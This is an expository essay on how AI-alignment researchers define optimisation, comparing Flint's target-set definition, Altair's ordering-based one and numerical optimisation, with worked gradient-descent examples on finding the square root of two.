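# Optimisation as steering, and how numerical optimisation, learned optimisers and utility maximisers fit within it

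## What people mean by optimisation

Mathematicians, engineers, economists and AI researchers use the word "optimisation" for different things. They apply it to a program that finds the square root of two, a neural network that plans its moves, an investor choosing between gambles, and a team building a house.

The program performs numerical optimisation by computing an input at which a given function takes its smallest value. The function might be (x² − 2)², which for positive x is zero only at the square root of two. The neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters adjusted by training. It searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, and a trained model that does this is called a mesa-optimiser. The investor acts as a utility maximiser, taking the gamble with the highest expected utility. The builders, their bricks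 and their blueprint form a system that tends to end in one of a small set of states, those with a finished house, from many starting arrangements and despite setbacks.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, have proposed that the house-building sense is the general one and the other three are special cases. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) compares an engineer who raises a nail factory's output per unit of cost with a computer that adjusts a variable x until some function of x reaches its minimum. Both are optimising, and the two activities clearly have something in common, but it isn't obvious what.

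### States, trajectories and orderings

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for getting from one state to the next. Math Insight's *The idea of a dynamical system*, a University of Minnesota teaching page, gives the example of a colony of bacteria in which every bacterium divides in two at each time step. The colony's state is the number of bacteria in it, and the rule is to double that number. A colony that starts with 3 bacteria passes through 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, and this sequence is its trajectory.

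A state must include everything the rule needs to work out what comes next. A photograph of a frictionless pendulum doesn't give enough information, because it shows the rod's angle but not its angular velocity, and the same angle can precede quite different motions. The angle and angular velocity together are enough. Beyond this requirement, whoever builds the model chooses how much detail to include. The bacteria model leaves out temperature, food and the position of every cell.

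The doubling rule doesn't make 24 bacteria better or worse than 12. Suppose a technician wants the colony to be as close as possible to 10. The distance from 10 can then serve as an objective function, which is a function whose value somebody wants to minimise (or, in other problems, maximise). Along the trajectory 3, 6, 12, 24, its values are 7, 4, 2 and 14. A state ordering contains less information. It ranks 12 above 6, 6 above 3, and 3 above 24, and it ranks 8 and 12 equally, but it doesn't include how much better one state is than another. Squaring the distance gives a different objective function, with values 49, 16, 4 and 196, but the same ordering. The ordering must rank any two states against each other, and it must be consistent, meaning that if 12 ranks above 6 and 6 ranks above 3, then 12 ranks above 3.

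The colony improves for two steps under the technician's ordering, then overshoots badly. The same growth is an improvement at every step, forever, under an ordering that always ranks more bacteria higher. A state's rank depends on the state itself, not on what it leads to. Five bacteria rank below six, even though five will become exactly ten at the next step.

### Altair's claim

In 2023 Alex Altair, an independent researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), claimed that numerical optimisation, mesa-optimisers and utility maximisers are all examples of optimisation, but that each is too specific to define it. Altair defines optimisation as a system's state moving up some ordering over time. Numerical optimisation also requires a mathematical function whose maximum or minimum somebody wants to find. A mesa-optimiser must work by search. A utility maximiser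 must have beliefs, a model of what its actions will do, and an objective or reward signal to guide its choices.

It is fairly easy to accept that the three concepts are narrow. Biological evolution has no beliefs or written objective, and a tree growing to its full height does not search through possible trees, but both seem to move in a definite direction that would be unlikely by chance. *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023) lists examples that a good definition has to classify, including numerical optimisation, a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap, a gas at thermal equilibrium, evolution, humans, AI systems and the entire universe. None of the three concepts was designed to cover such a wide range.

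It is less obvious that the broad sense covers all three narrow ones. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, separates systems that solve a computational problem, such as a computer running an equation solver, from systems that push their environment in some direction, such as a human being. The solver's answer may stay in memory and affect nothing else, so whether anything has moved up an ordering depends on whether the memory counts as part of the system. Flint holds that it does, and insists on describing the whole physical computer, including its memory, so that nothing outside the description optimises any part of the system.

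The investor poses a different problem, because someone who takes the gamble with the highest expected utility can still lose. The state then moves down the ordering even though the choice was right. Yudkowsky (2008) had already noted in *Optimization* that judging choices under uncertainty requires a utility function as well as a ranking of outcomes. So Altair's inclusion claim can't be true merely by definition. For each narrow sense, someone has to specify which state is moving and which ordering it is moving up.

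### Why alignment theorists wanted a general sense

Arguments about the risks of AI apply the word "optimisation" to systems whose mechanisms have very little in common. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) applies it to learning algorithms, which search for good network parameters, and to planning algorithms, which search for good plans. The paper also extends it, only as an analogy, to evolution and to the human brains that evolution produced. The word should mean the same thing throughout any single argument that covers all of these systems.

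The usage is still current. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that researchers pursue under the name of alignment, one of which is to avoid a takeover by AI. Under that ideal, the concern is AI systems that optimise for, or bring about, some target state of affairs in the real world, and a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable real-world effects. This formulation doesn't specify how the system would do so, and the same outcome would be equally alarming whether it came from search, a utility function or trained habits.

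Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is both necessary and sufficient for discussing AI that could affect humanity as a whole. If an AI's outputs lead to human extinction, it doesn't matter whether someone dismissed it as a mere mechanism that is "not really intelligent". And an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future can't do much harm or good on a global scale, whatever else is true of it.

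Such a broad word also makes bad inferences easy. Training optimises an image classifier for low error, but it doesn't follow that the classifier itself optimises for low error. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what people or processes have optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if it optimises for anything, and they hold that image classifiers in general do no optimising of their own. An argument from the power of training to the goals of the trained model has to move from the first sense to the second at some point, and using the same word for both can hide where it does so.

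A general definition is also useful mathematically, because it lets a theorist prove things about every optimiser at once without knowing how any of them works. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a map with three inputs: an amount of optimising power k, a function g that assigns a value to each state of the world, and a starting probability distribution p over those states. The output is a new probability distribution over the same states. When k is zero, the output is p. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls. In the limit, it approaches the highest value g can reach, and nearly all of the probability falls on states with values close to that.

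When the number of states is finite, one map that meets these conditions multiplies each state's starting probability by e raised to the power k·g(x), then rescales so that the total is 1. If two equally likely states are worth 0 and 1, the better one ends up with a probability of about 0.73 at k = 1 and about 0.99995 at k = 10. A cruder map that moves all the probability to a best state as soon as k exceeds zero also meets the conditions. Cross and colleagues call an AI's value function catastrophic only if optimising for it drives human value to its lowest possible level in the limit, for every starting distribution and every optimiser that fits the definition. Because this covers such different optimisers, their result that catastrophic value functions can pass a given alignment test doesn't depend on guesses about the AI's internal design.

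### From 2008 to 2026

*Optimization*, which Yudkowsky published on 13 September 2008, describes a powerful intelligence as something that steers reality into regions high in its preference ordering. That October, *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) set out how to quantify this steering. Yudkowsky preferred "optimization process" to "optimizer", partly to include natural selection and partly because building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, not a single person.

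The word's meaning narrowed in 2019, when a paper by Hubinger and colleagues reserved "optimizer" for systems that search internally. The paper is dated 11 June, but it had begun to appear as blog posts shortly before, and Demski (2019) replied to those posts on 2 June in *Selection vs Control*. Demski objected that the definition covered only selection, where a process can try out and score many options before keeping one, and left out control, where a system such as a guided missile gets a single path and can't undo its actions. Skalse's two senses followed in August.

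Flint's June 2020 essay widened the meaning of "optimisation" again by shifting the focus from the optimiser to the optimising system, which includes both what does the optimising and what it acts on. Altair's 2023 attempt to fit the earlier senses into one framework built on this history, especially Yudkowsky's version. Like Altair's definition, the one Cross and colleagues gave in August 2026 does not depend on mechanism, but it requires more than an ordering because it uses expected values of g, and an ordering alone has no expected value.

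Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, a page from Cross and colleagues' research group, says that the field has no accepted formal definition of optimisation and that people tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it. Dovetail's *Optimization* describes it in one line as steering the future into a smaller region of the space of states, and warns that researchers disagree about the intuitive idea as well as the formal one.

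### Three questions for comparing definitions

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we ask, for each definition, what changes state, where the criterion comes from, and what kind of evidence would settle whether a system is optimising.

A chess program changes its memory as it scores possible lines of play, and changes the board when it moves. These are two different trajectories, and the program can do well on one and badly on the other. It may find the best line by its own scoring and still lose because the scoring was poor. Definitions also differ on whether the thing that changes must be separate from the thing that changes it. A robot carrying a vase can be divided into a part that optimises and a part that it optimises. Flint argues that a tree can't be divided this way, and that it is a mistake to look inside it for the part that does the optimising.

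The criterion can be written in the system or supplied by an observer. The program that finds the square root of two has its objective in its code, and Hubinger and colleagues require every optimiser to contain some such objective. Altair treats the ordering as an input from the person doing the analysis and doesn't assume that anything in the system represents it, so evolution and rolling balls can count as optimisation. But an observer who may choose any ordering can choose one that puts whatever happened at the top. After thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, for example, the observer could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that the observer should infer the preferences from part of the evidence and use them to predict the rest. If describing the supposed mind takes more words than it saves in describing the events, the observer has no reason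 to believe in it.

Whether a machine counts as an optimiser can depend on the kind of evidence used. The program that finds the square root of two by successive improvement produces the same result as one that prints the digits from storage. Yudkowsky's measure therefore can't distinguish them, because it is based on how improbable so good a result would be without optimisation. Flint looks at how a system behaves when disturbed. If the current estimate is overwritten halfway through, the improving program recovers, whereas the printing program prints the wrong answer if its stored digits are changed. Hubinger and colleagues would look for a search inside both programs, because they hold that inputs and outputs alone can't establish that a system is an optimiser.

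These questions are more useful for classifying definitions of optimisation than for classifying systems. Demski came to suspect that even selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. The chess program looks like a controller to its opponent, who sees a series of irrevocable moves, and like a selector to its programmer, who can watch it try thousands of moves and discard nearly all of them.

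## Numerical optimisation: finding the extremum of a function

Numerical optimisation is the easiest of the three narrow senses to make precise, so it is a good first test of Altair's claim. In their textbook *Engineering Design Optimization*, Martins and Ning note that people often use "optimisation" to mean improvement. Its mathematical meaning is finding the best possible solution by changing the variables one controls, often within constraints. Something can improve and still fall short of the best possible, or be the best possible from the start.

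### Problems, algorithms and solutions

An optimisation problem consists of an objective function f and a feasible set of allowed inputs. A point x* in the feasible set is a global minimum if f(x*) ≤ f(x) for every feasible x. It is a local minimum if the same holds for every feasible x within some positive distance of x*. Maximising f is the same problem as minimising −f.

The function f(x) = (x² − 2)², with every real number feasible, has global minima at √2 and −√2, where its value is 0. At x = 0 its value is 4, higher than at any nearby point, so 0 is a local maximum. Changing the feasible set can change the solution. If only the numbers from 2 to 3 are feasible, the minimum is at 2, even though the function slopes steeply there. If only fractions are feasible, there is no minimum, because fractions can get arbitrarily close to √2 but never equal it. A function can also have a local minimum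 but no global one. Over the real numbers, x³ − 3x has a local minimum at 1 but falls without limit as x becomes more negative.

This definition does not include a procedure for finding the solution. An algorithm is such a procedure, and many algorithms can solve the same problem. The solution is a point, and it is optimal whether or not anyone looked for it. A square tile with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of length √2, which minimises (x² − 2)², though the tile's maker was not trying to minimise that function. An optimisation algorithm can also run for years without producing a solution. So "this is optimal" does not imply "something optimised this", or vice versa.

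The problem as written can also differ from what its writer wanted. Martins and Ning give the example of an engineer who minimises a structure's weight but forgets to set a lower limit on its thickness. The algorithm then arrives at negative sizes, because these give negative weights. The result is useless, even though the algorithm has handled the written problem correctly.

### Gradient descent and the square root of two

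Flint's program for finding √2 minimises (x² − 2)² by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the current estimate in the direction in which the function falls. The slope of f at x is 4x(x² − 2). If the slope is negative, the function falls as x increases, so the estimate should go up. The program therefore subtracts the slope, multiplied by a small number η called the step size:

x_next = x − 4ηx(x² − 2)

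With η = 0.05 this simplifies to x_next = x(1.4 − 0.2x²). From a first estimate of 1, the run goes as follows.

| Updates | Estimate | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.3136 |
| 2 | 1.3344 | 0.0481 |
| 3 | 1.3929 | 0.0036 |
| 4 | 1.4096 | 0.00017 |
| 5 | 1.4133 | 0.000007 |

With a step size of 0.05, each update close to √2 reduces the error to about a fifth of its previous size. The program in *The ground of optimization* uses a step size of 0.001, which leaves 98.4% of the error each time. It stops when the absolute value of the slope is below 10⁻⁸, which takes roughly 1,300 updates, compared with 14 at a step size of 0.05.

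Flint's program also computes the objective's value on every pass but never uses it, so deleting that line wouldn't change the answer. The simplified rule x(1.4 − 0.2x²) doesn't contain (x² − 2)², and doubling the objective while halving the step size would give the same rule. So the updates alone don't determine a unique objective.

Suppose someone opens a debugger after the third update and replaces 1.393 with 0.5. The next estimates are 0.675, 0.883, 1.099, 1.273, 1.370 and 1.404, and the run ends at √2 as before. Flint contrasts this with most computer code, where overwriting a variable mid-calculation usually causes a crash or a wrong answer. Gradient descent recovers because each update depends only on the current estimate, so overwriting the estimate is equivalent to starting the program from the new value. The program therefore recovers from an overwrite if and only if the new value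 would also have worked as a starting value.

### Where recovery fails

Not every starting value works. Each update multiplies the estimate x by 1.4 − 0.2x², which is zero when x² = 7 and −1 when x² = 12. If the estimate is above √7, the update changes its sign, and if it is above √12, the update also increases its magnitude.

| Starting estimate | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stays at 0, where the slope is zero |
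| Between 0 and √7 (about 2.646) | Reaches √2 |
| Exactly √7 | Lands on 0 and stays there |
| Between √7 and about 3.315 | Changes sign once, then reaches −√2 |
| Between about 3.315 and 3.438 | Changes sign twice, then reaches √2 |
| Exactly √12 (about 3.464) | Alternates between √12 and −√12 forever |
| Above √12 | Grows without limit, changing sign each time |

Between 3.438 and √12, further bands lead alternately to −√2 and √2, each narrower than the last. Negative starts behave the same way with the signs reversed, so small negative starts reach −√2. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3, the next value is −1.2 and the program finds the wrong root. With 4, the next values are −7.2, about 65 and about −54,000.

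*The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses gradient descent on ¼(x² − 1)², which is the same problem on a different scale. With a step size of a, the two minima are stable when a is between 0 and 1, and the first step changes the estimate's sign if the starting x satisfies x² > 1 + 1/a. For Flint's function, a = 8η, so the minima stop being stable at η = 0.125. At η = 0.15, a run that starts from 1 ends up alternating between about 1.03 and 1.61 instead of settling at √2.

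Larger problems can be even less predictable. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, the problem of writing one table of numbers as a product of others. Near the critical step size, arbitrarily small changes to the starting point can change which solution gradient descent reaches, or lead it to a saddle point, a flat point that is not a minimum.

In Flint's square-root example, fewer than 2% of the possible starting values lead to a root, and some of those lead to −√2. Flint describes the basin of attraction as every number that the computer can represent, and the target set as √2 alone. But with Flint's step size of 0.001, starts larger in magnitude than about 22.4 diverge until Python stops with an overflow error. Starts within about 10⁻⁹ of zero end the program immediately, because the slope there is already small enough to pass the stopping test.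 Between these limits, negative starts mostly reach −√2. The numbers that Python can represent span roughly 2,000 doublings in size, with about the same number in each, and only about 34 of these doublings lie between the limits.

This mistake concerns one example and does little to weaken Flint's general idea. The same essay holds that every basin has an edge. But the basin depends on the algorithm, including its step size, so it can't be determined from the problem alone. An ancient method for finding √2 replaces x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. It reaches √2 from every positive starting point, so its basin for the same solution is much larger.

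### Solvers as dynamical systems

Gradient descent fits the definition of a dynamical system directly. The state is the current estimate, and the update is the rule for getting to the next one. The mathematics becomes simpler if the steps shrink until the estimate moves continuously. This gives the gradient flow, in which x changes at a rate equal to minus the slope:

dx/dt = −f′(x)

By the chain rule, the objective then changes at the rate f′(x) · dx/dt = −f′(x)². A square can't be negative, so the objective never rises, and it falls wherever the slope isn't zero. A function of the state that never rises along any trajectory is called a Lyapunov function. Engineers use such functions to show that a system will settle down without solving its equations of motion. Here the equation is also easy to solve. Starting from 1, the estimate at time t is the square root of 2/(1 + e^(−16t)), which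 climbs towards √2 without overshooting.

An objective can keep falling without approaching a minimum. Under gradient flow on e^(−x), for example, x increases forever and the objective keeps falling, but the function has no minimum. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021), a review by control engineers at ETH Zürich, gives conditions that rule this out. Roughly, the slope must vary without sudden jumps, and the region where the objective is no higher than some value c must be bounded. Every trajectory that starts in that region then approaches the points where the slope is zero. The function (x² − 2)² meets these conditions for every starting point, so its gradient flow never diverges. Trajectories that start at positive x approach √2, those that start at negative x approach −√2, and one that starts at 0 stays there.

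The square-root program therefore diverges only because its steps have finite size. With η = 0.05, each update lowers the objective when the estimate is between −√12 and √12, unless the estimate is already at 0 or one of the roots. Beyond those limits, each update raises the objective. Even within them, an update from √7 lowers the objective from 25 to 4 but leaves the estimate at 0, a local maximum.

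Some algorithms work even though the objective f sometimes rises. Gradient descent with momentum treats the estimate x like a ball rolling with friction, with acceleration −f′(x) − γv, where v is its velocity and γ is a positive friction constant. The ball can roll through the minimum and partly up the other side. The state now includes velocity as well as position, and a suitable Lyapunov function is the total energy, f(x) + ½v², which changes at the rate −γv² and so never rises. If states are ranked by energy rather than by the objective alone, the algorithm never moves to a worse state, even when the objective rises.

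Momentum methods use ideas from Newton's laws. In *On the Mathematics of the Natural Physics of Optimization*, Ross (2026) asks whether optimisation algorithms obey their own natural laws of motion, and tries to derive them from optimal control, the theory of how best to steer a system over time.

### Connecting a solver to a physical system

If an algorithm is a dynamical system, an engineer can connect it to a machine and let the two run together. Hauswirth and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of solving a problem on a computer first and then acting on the answer. Suppose a machine's output y equals its input u plus an unknown disturbance d, and the engineer wants to minimise (y² − 2)². An engineer who assumes no disturbance will set the input to √2, or about 1.414. If the disturbance is really 0.3, the output is 1.714 and the objective is about 0.88. A controller that measures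 the output and keeps adjusting the input by gradient descent will settle at an input of about 1.114, which brings the output to √2, without being given the size of the disturbance.

The controller in this example still needs information about how the output responds to the input. Extremum seeking, which became popular in the 1950s and 1960s, can work without it. The controller adds a small wave to the input, measures the objective, and multiplies the measurement by the same wave. The product, averaged over a full cycle, is approximately proportional to the slope, so the controller can move the input downhill without a formula for the function. Engineers have used extremum seeking to get the most power out of solar panels and wind turbines.

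Connecting the algorithm to a machine can also remove the guarantee that gradient flow provides. Hauswirth and colleagues simulate a controller that minimises (y² − 1)² by adjusting the input of a machine whose output follows that input with a lag and some oscillation. Gradient flow alone goes to the minimum at 1 from the chosen starting point. The combined system goes to 1, goes to −1 or diverges, depending on the controller's gain, which sets how aggressively it adjusts the input. A standard stability test shows that neither minimum is stable for this machine once the gain exceeds 0.25. The objective alone is no longer a Lyapunov function because the machine has its own state, which also affects how the system evolves.

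The review discusses applications to electricity grids and congestion in communication networks, where conditions change too quickly or unpredictably to rely on a single calculation made in advance. Newer work such as *Safe Feedback Optimization through Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adds tools from control engineering that keep a system's state within safe limits.

### What a solver steers

A grid controller changes the grid, whereas the square-root program changes only the contents of a computer's memory. The program still fits Altair's sense of optimisation if the analyst takes the stored estimate as the state and ranks estimates by their objective values. A run that starts from 1 moves up that ordering at every update, but a run that starts from 4 moves down it. Both runs execute the same optimisation algorithm, so running such an algorithm isn't enough to count as optimisation in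 the broad sense.

Readers of Skalse's post *Two senses of “optimizer”* disagreed about whether this confinement to memory is real. One argued that a solver is always a physical process rearranging the matter of a computer, so every solver optimises its environment. Another replied that any running computer changes its surroundings somehow, but that optimising them means systematically bringing about a particular state. Skalse accepted that every solver can be seen as acting on its environment, but doubted that this view was informative and thought it misleading in many cases.

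The second reader's distinction seems right. The square-root program's search moves the memory cell towards √2, and although running the program warms the room slightly, the search doesn't push the room towards any particular temperature. This satisfies the definition if the cell counts as part of the system, but it gives no reason to expect the solver to steer anything else. A harder case from the same discussion is a powerful solver that is given a description of how the world works and finds a plan for achieving some goal, but doesn't carry it out. The solver still changes only its own memory, but if a person follows the plan, the person and the solver together steer the world.

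A solver also doesn't always tend towards the optimum. If we add x to the objective, making it (x² − 2)² + x, the two minima no longer have equal values. The better one is near −1.473, with a value of about −1.44, and the worse one is near 1.347, with a value of about 1.38. Gradient descent from 1 with a step size of 0.05 goes to the worse one, and returns there if someone overwrites the estimate with 0.5. Reliable recovery shows that the solver has a target set, but that set needn't contain the solution to the problem. For this reason, *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (Shu, 2026) separates the best point a system can reach from the true optimum.

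### A solver with no improving estimate

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Flint's essay that the definition requires an earlier state outside the target set and a later one inside it. But a program can minimise a convex function (one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points) by differentiating it symbolically and solving for the point where the slope is zero. For (x − 3)², the slope is 2x − 6, which is zero at x = 3. The program finds this answer without improving on an earlier estimate.

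Flint found the case fascinating, but asked why needing time should count against a definition. Wentworth answered that "find the x that minimises f(x)" has no time in it, so it would be very surprising if time were essential to optimisation. Wentworth also mentioned processes that test many options in parallel and then pick the best. These have no improving sequence of estimates either.

One possible defence is that the algebraic solver is a physical computer, which begins without the answer, 3, in its memory and ends with it there. If we rank memory states containing 3 above all others, the computer's state improves in a single jump. This makes the solver an optimiser in Altair's broad sense, but the argument is too permissive, because a program that merely copies a stored 3 to its output makes the same jump.

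Flint's emphasis on disturbances gives a more useful comparison. If someone changes the 6 in 2x − 6 to an 8 before the program solves the equation, the answer will be 4 and nothing will correct it. Gradient descent corrects changes to its current estimate, but not changes to the rest of the program. For example, changing the 2 in its formula for the slope would make it find the root of a different number. Flint acknowledges this and claims robustness only for the estimate.

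The two programs differ in their ability to recover from a change to the estimate, which comes from the loop rather than the number of steps. On (x − 3)², gradient descent with a step size of ½ gives x − ½ · 2(x − 3) = 3, so it reaches the minimum in one update from any start. If the program keeps looping, it will also undo any later change to the estimate at the next update. An algebraic solver would do the same if it ran in a loop that repeatedly solved the problem and rewrote the answer.

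Some solvers find an extremum algebraically, and by any ordinary standard they perform numerical optimisation. Iterative methods are still common even where a formula exists. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, has an exact algebraic solution, but people usually compute it iteratively. Minimising (x² − 2)² algebraically gives the symbol √2, and getting its digits takes a further calculation, which is often iterative.

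Wentworth's objection therefore shows that not all numerical optimisation is a special case of Flint's optimising systems. A computation counts as numerical optimisation because its output solves the problem, or nearly does, however it got there. Flint's definition depends on how a system behaves along the way and what happens when something disturbs it. Iterative solvers meet this definition within their basins, but an algebraic solver that runs once and stops does not. Altair's sense can include both, though whether it includes the algebraic solver depends entirely on how the analyst chooses the state and ordering.

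## Optimisation as steering a system toward target states

Flint's definition treats recovery from disturbance as the defining feature of an optimising system. If someone knocks down a wall of a half-built house, for example, the builders put it back up, whereas an algebraic solver that has already stopped doesn't correct its answer if someone overwrites it. Altair's definition requires only that the system's state move up an ordering of states.

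### The house in the sealed chamber

Flint imagines a closed chamber containing builders, food, beds, lights, a power source, building materials and a blueprint, along with instructions and incentives for the builders. If nobody interferes, the contents tend to end up as a house. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a target set of states from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations.

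The target set contains every state of the chamber in which there is a house matching the blueprint. It has many members, because details such as the exact position of a nail or whether the builders are asleep can vary. But it is tiny compared with the basin, which contains every state with capable builders and usable materials, wherever the bricks lie. A state in which the chamber's atoms have been thoroughly scrambled is outside the basin, because it has no builders and no tendency towards a house.

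"Tends" is the loosest word in the definition. Flint doesn't specify how much of the basin must lead to the target set, or whether the system has to get there. Suppose the builders put up one wall a day and an intruder removes two every night. The builders will never finish, though they would if the intruder stopped coming. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pointed out in the comments on Flint's essay that the definition must either require the system to reach the target set or include some way of telling whether it is getting closer.

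A perturbation is a change to the state that the system's own rule doesn't produce. One reviewer of the essay called this part of the definition redundant, because a disturbed system that is still in the basin will head for the target set anyway, as the square-root program does. This is nearly right, except that a basin could consist of isolated states surrounded by states that don't lead to the target set. Undisturbed runs would succeed, but almost any disturbance would make them fail. The requirement excludes such systems because states near the trajectory must belong to the basin too. Flint acknowledges that dynamical systems theory has a very similar concept, the attractor.

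### Balls, a satellite, a tree and a face recogniser

A ball in a valley is a simple optimising system. The basin contains every position in the valley, and the target set contains the low points. If someone moves or pushes the ball on the way, it still ends up at a low point. Flint doesn't mention friction, but the example needs it, because a frictionless ball would roll back and forth forever.

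Flint says that billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one of them a few inches changes where they come to rest. That rules out any particular arrangement of balls as the target, but the table is still an optimising system if the target set is all the states in which every ball is at rest. These are a tiny part of all possible states, which include the balls' velocities, and friction brings the balls to one of them however often someone disturbs them. One of Flint's readers found another target set by removing the friction, since the balls would then keep bouncing until they fell into the pockets.

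A satellite in orbit is Flint's other negative example. If a satellite circling 7,000 km from the centre of the Earth is made 1% faster, the far point of its orbit moves out by about 290 km, and nothing brings it back. Later in the essay, Flint gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into and returns to. This contradicts the earlier classification, which is correct for an ideal orbit. The same reader noted that a real satellite in a low orbit gradually loses speed to the thin air and ends up as burnt debris on the ground, so it does have a target set, though not one its owners want. If it has thrusters that correct its path, the target set is the intended orbit, and the drag becomes a perturbation.

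Flint's tree grows in a sealed region 100 metres on each side. The target set contains every state in which the tree has reached its full size, and the basin contains every state with a viable tree or seed. Cutting off a branch changes which full-grown state the tree reaches, but not its tendency to grow to full size. Even a tree cut down at the base can sprout a new trunk.

According to Flint, a neural network that recognises faces is not an optimising system if it is feed-forward, meaning that the calculation passes through each layer only once. Such a network takes a large set of starting images to a small final set, the single answer "face", but it does not correct disturbances. If someone changes the answer after the last layer has produced it, no later step changes it back. The same network could be part of an optimising system if an engineer put it in a camera that keeps turning to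 hold a face in the centre of the picture. Each new image would then show how far off-centre the face was, and the motor would reduce the error.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint doesn't treat optimisation as all or nothing, and compares optimising systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability.

A system's robustness depends on how many of its dimensions one can disturb, and how far along each, without changing where it tends to go. A ball rolling down a valley will stop at a barrier built across it. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot makes the system robust to barriers but adds new weaknesses, because flipping a single bit in the robot's memory can disable it.

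This comparison is harder to quantify. In *draft the optimization toolbox*, Altair notes that a change in a particle's position isn't directly comparable with a change in its momentum, and doubts that there is a single intuitive measure of robustness. Altair suggests an experiment in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. One pattern, the glider gun, repeatedly produces small moving patterns called gliders. The experimenter would flip one cell, run the grid for 1,000 steps, count the gliders, and repeat this for every other cell. Altair had not run the experiment, but expected most flips either to make no difference or to destroy the gun.

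Duality is the extent to which the part of a system that optimises can be separated from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality because it can cope with many changes to the vase but very few to itself. A tree has no duality. Its DNA is the best candidate for a separate optimising part, since it stays the same as the tree grows, but every cell has its own copy, damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell.

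Altair's experiment could also help to locate an optimiser. If flipping certain cells destroys the optimisation, it is reasonable to say the optimiser is in those cells. But flipping cells in an empty area might create a glider that travels across the grid and wrecks the gun, even though the empty area was not part of the gun.

Retargetability is the extent to which a microscopic change can give a system a new target set while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few bits in a robot's memory can make it take the vase to a different place, but no microscopic change to a ball in a valley will make it settle somewhere else. A tree is an intermediate case, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once.

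Flint suggests that retargetability may be related to what people mean by an agent. Retargetability can't be enough, since anyone can retarget a thermostat by turning the dial. The reviewer who found the perturbation clause redundant argued that agency also requires learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in.

### Altair's crater and rocket

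Altair imagines sending many simple probes to a planet where fog hides the surface. Large craters cover the planet, so the probes roll far from where they land and gather in clusters. A later mission collects samples and sends them back to Earth in a rocket. A probe needs almost no internal structure to reach the bottom of a crater, but the rocket needs working sensors, computers and engines to reach Earth.

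The probe in a crater and the rocket are both examples of optimisation in Altair's sense because the state moves up an ordering. For the probe, lower positions rank higher. For the rocket, states with the samples safely on Earth rank above all others, which rank about equally. Samples waiting in a working rocket therefore rank about the same as samples scattered by an explosion, and the rocket moves up the ordering only when it reaches Earth.

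*Order-theoretic optimization*, a page of Dovetail's wiki, treats time as an ordering too. The definition depends on which of two moments came first, not on how far apart they were, so it works equally well for a computer that updates in steps and a ball that moves continuously.

A probe can roll through the lowest point of a crater and partway up the other side, which moves it down the ordering for a while. An investor may accept a worse position now for a better one later. Altair allows for such dips by comparing an earlier state with a later one and ignoring what happens in between. The result can depend on which two moments the analyst compares. If the second moment is when the probe has climbed back to its original height, no optimisation has taken place by this measure.

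### Where the definitions disagree

Altair's definition can apply to a single run. Suppose some billiard balls happen to stop in a neat triangle. Their state has moved up an ordering that ranks arrangements by how close they are to a triangle, so this counts as optimisation. It doesn't count under Flint's definition, because a slight nudge to one ball would almost certainly have spoiled the triangle. Altair therefore deals with luck separately, in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, by asking whether some mechanism explains the result better than chance.

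The disagreement reverses once the builders have finished their house. The state is no longer moving up the ordering, so no optimisation is taking place in Altair's sense. But the builders would repair any damage, so the chamber is still an optimising system in Flint's sense.

Flint defines optimisation by what a system would do if it were disturbed, whereas Altair defines it by what the system did. A recording of one undisturbed run, however detailed, therefore can't establish that a system satisfies Flint's definition. This makes Flint's definition harder to apply but more useful to someone who wants to stop a system, because it directly concerns whether moving a wall or cutting a wire will be enough. Altair can also ask whether a system would withstand such changes, but treats robustness as a further property of optimisation, not as part of the definition.

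Flint describes the destination with a target set of states, and Altair describes the direction with an ordering over states. Any target set can be turned into an ordering by ranking everything inside it above everything outside, which is what Altair does for the rocket. The reverse is harder, as Ngo showed with an agent that always wants to go faster. No set of states can be its target, because it will try to exceed any speed it reaches.

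An object with mass can approach the speed of light but never reach it, so that speed can't serve as the agent's target. We could instead define the target set as all states in which the agent moves faster than 90% of the speed of light. The agent might reliably reach this set and return to it after a disturbance. But the choice of 90% would be arbitrary, and the definition would omit that the agent keeps accelerating afterwards. Every speed below the limit defines a similar set, and no state belongs to all of them. Ordering states by speed describes the agent's goal completely. Flint's essay contains a similar case, a person trying to make money, and notes that a bank balance has no upper limit.

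*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states an agent pursues from the success metric that shapes this pursuit. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some results more than others. The reward is the success metric, and the target states are the ones the trained system pursues. These may not match, so the ordering an analyst takes from the reward may differ from the one they would get by watching where the system goes.

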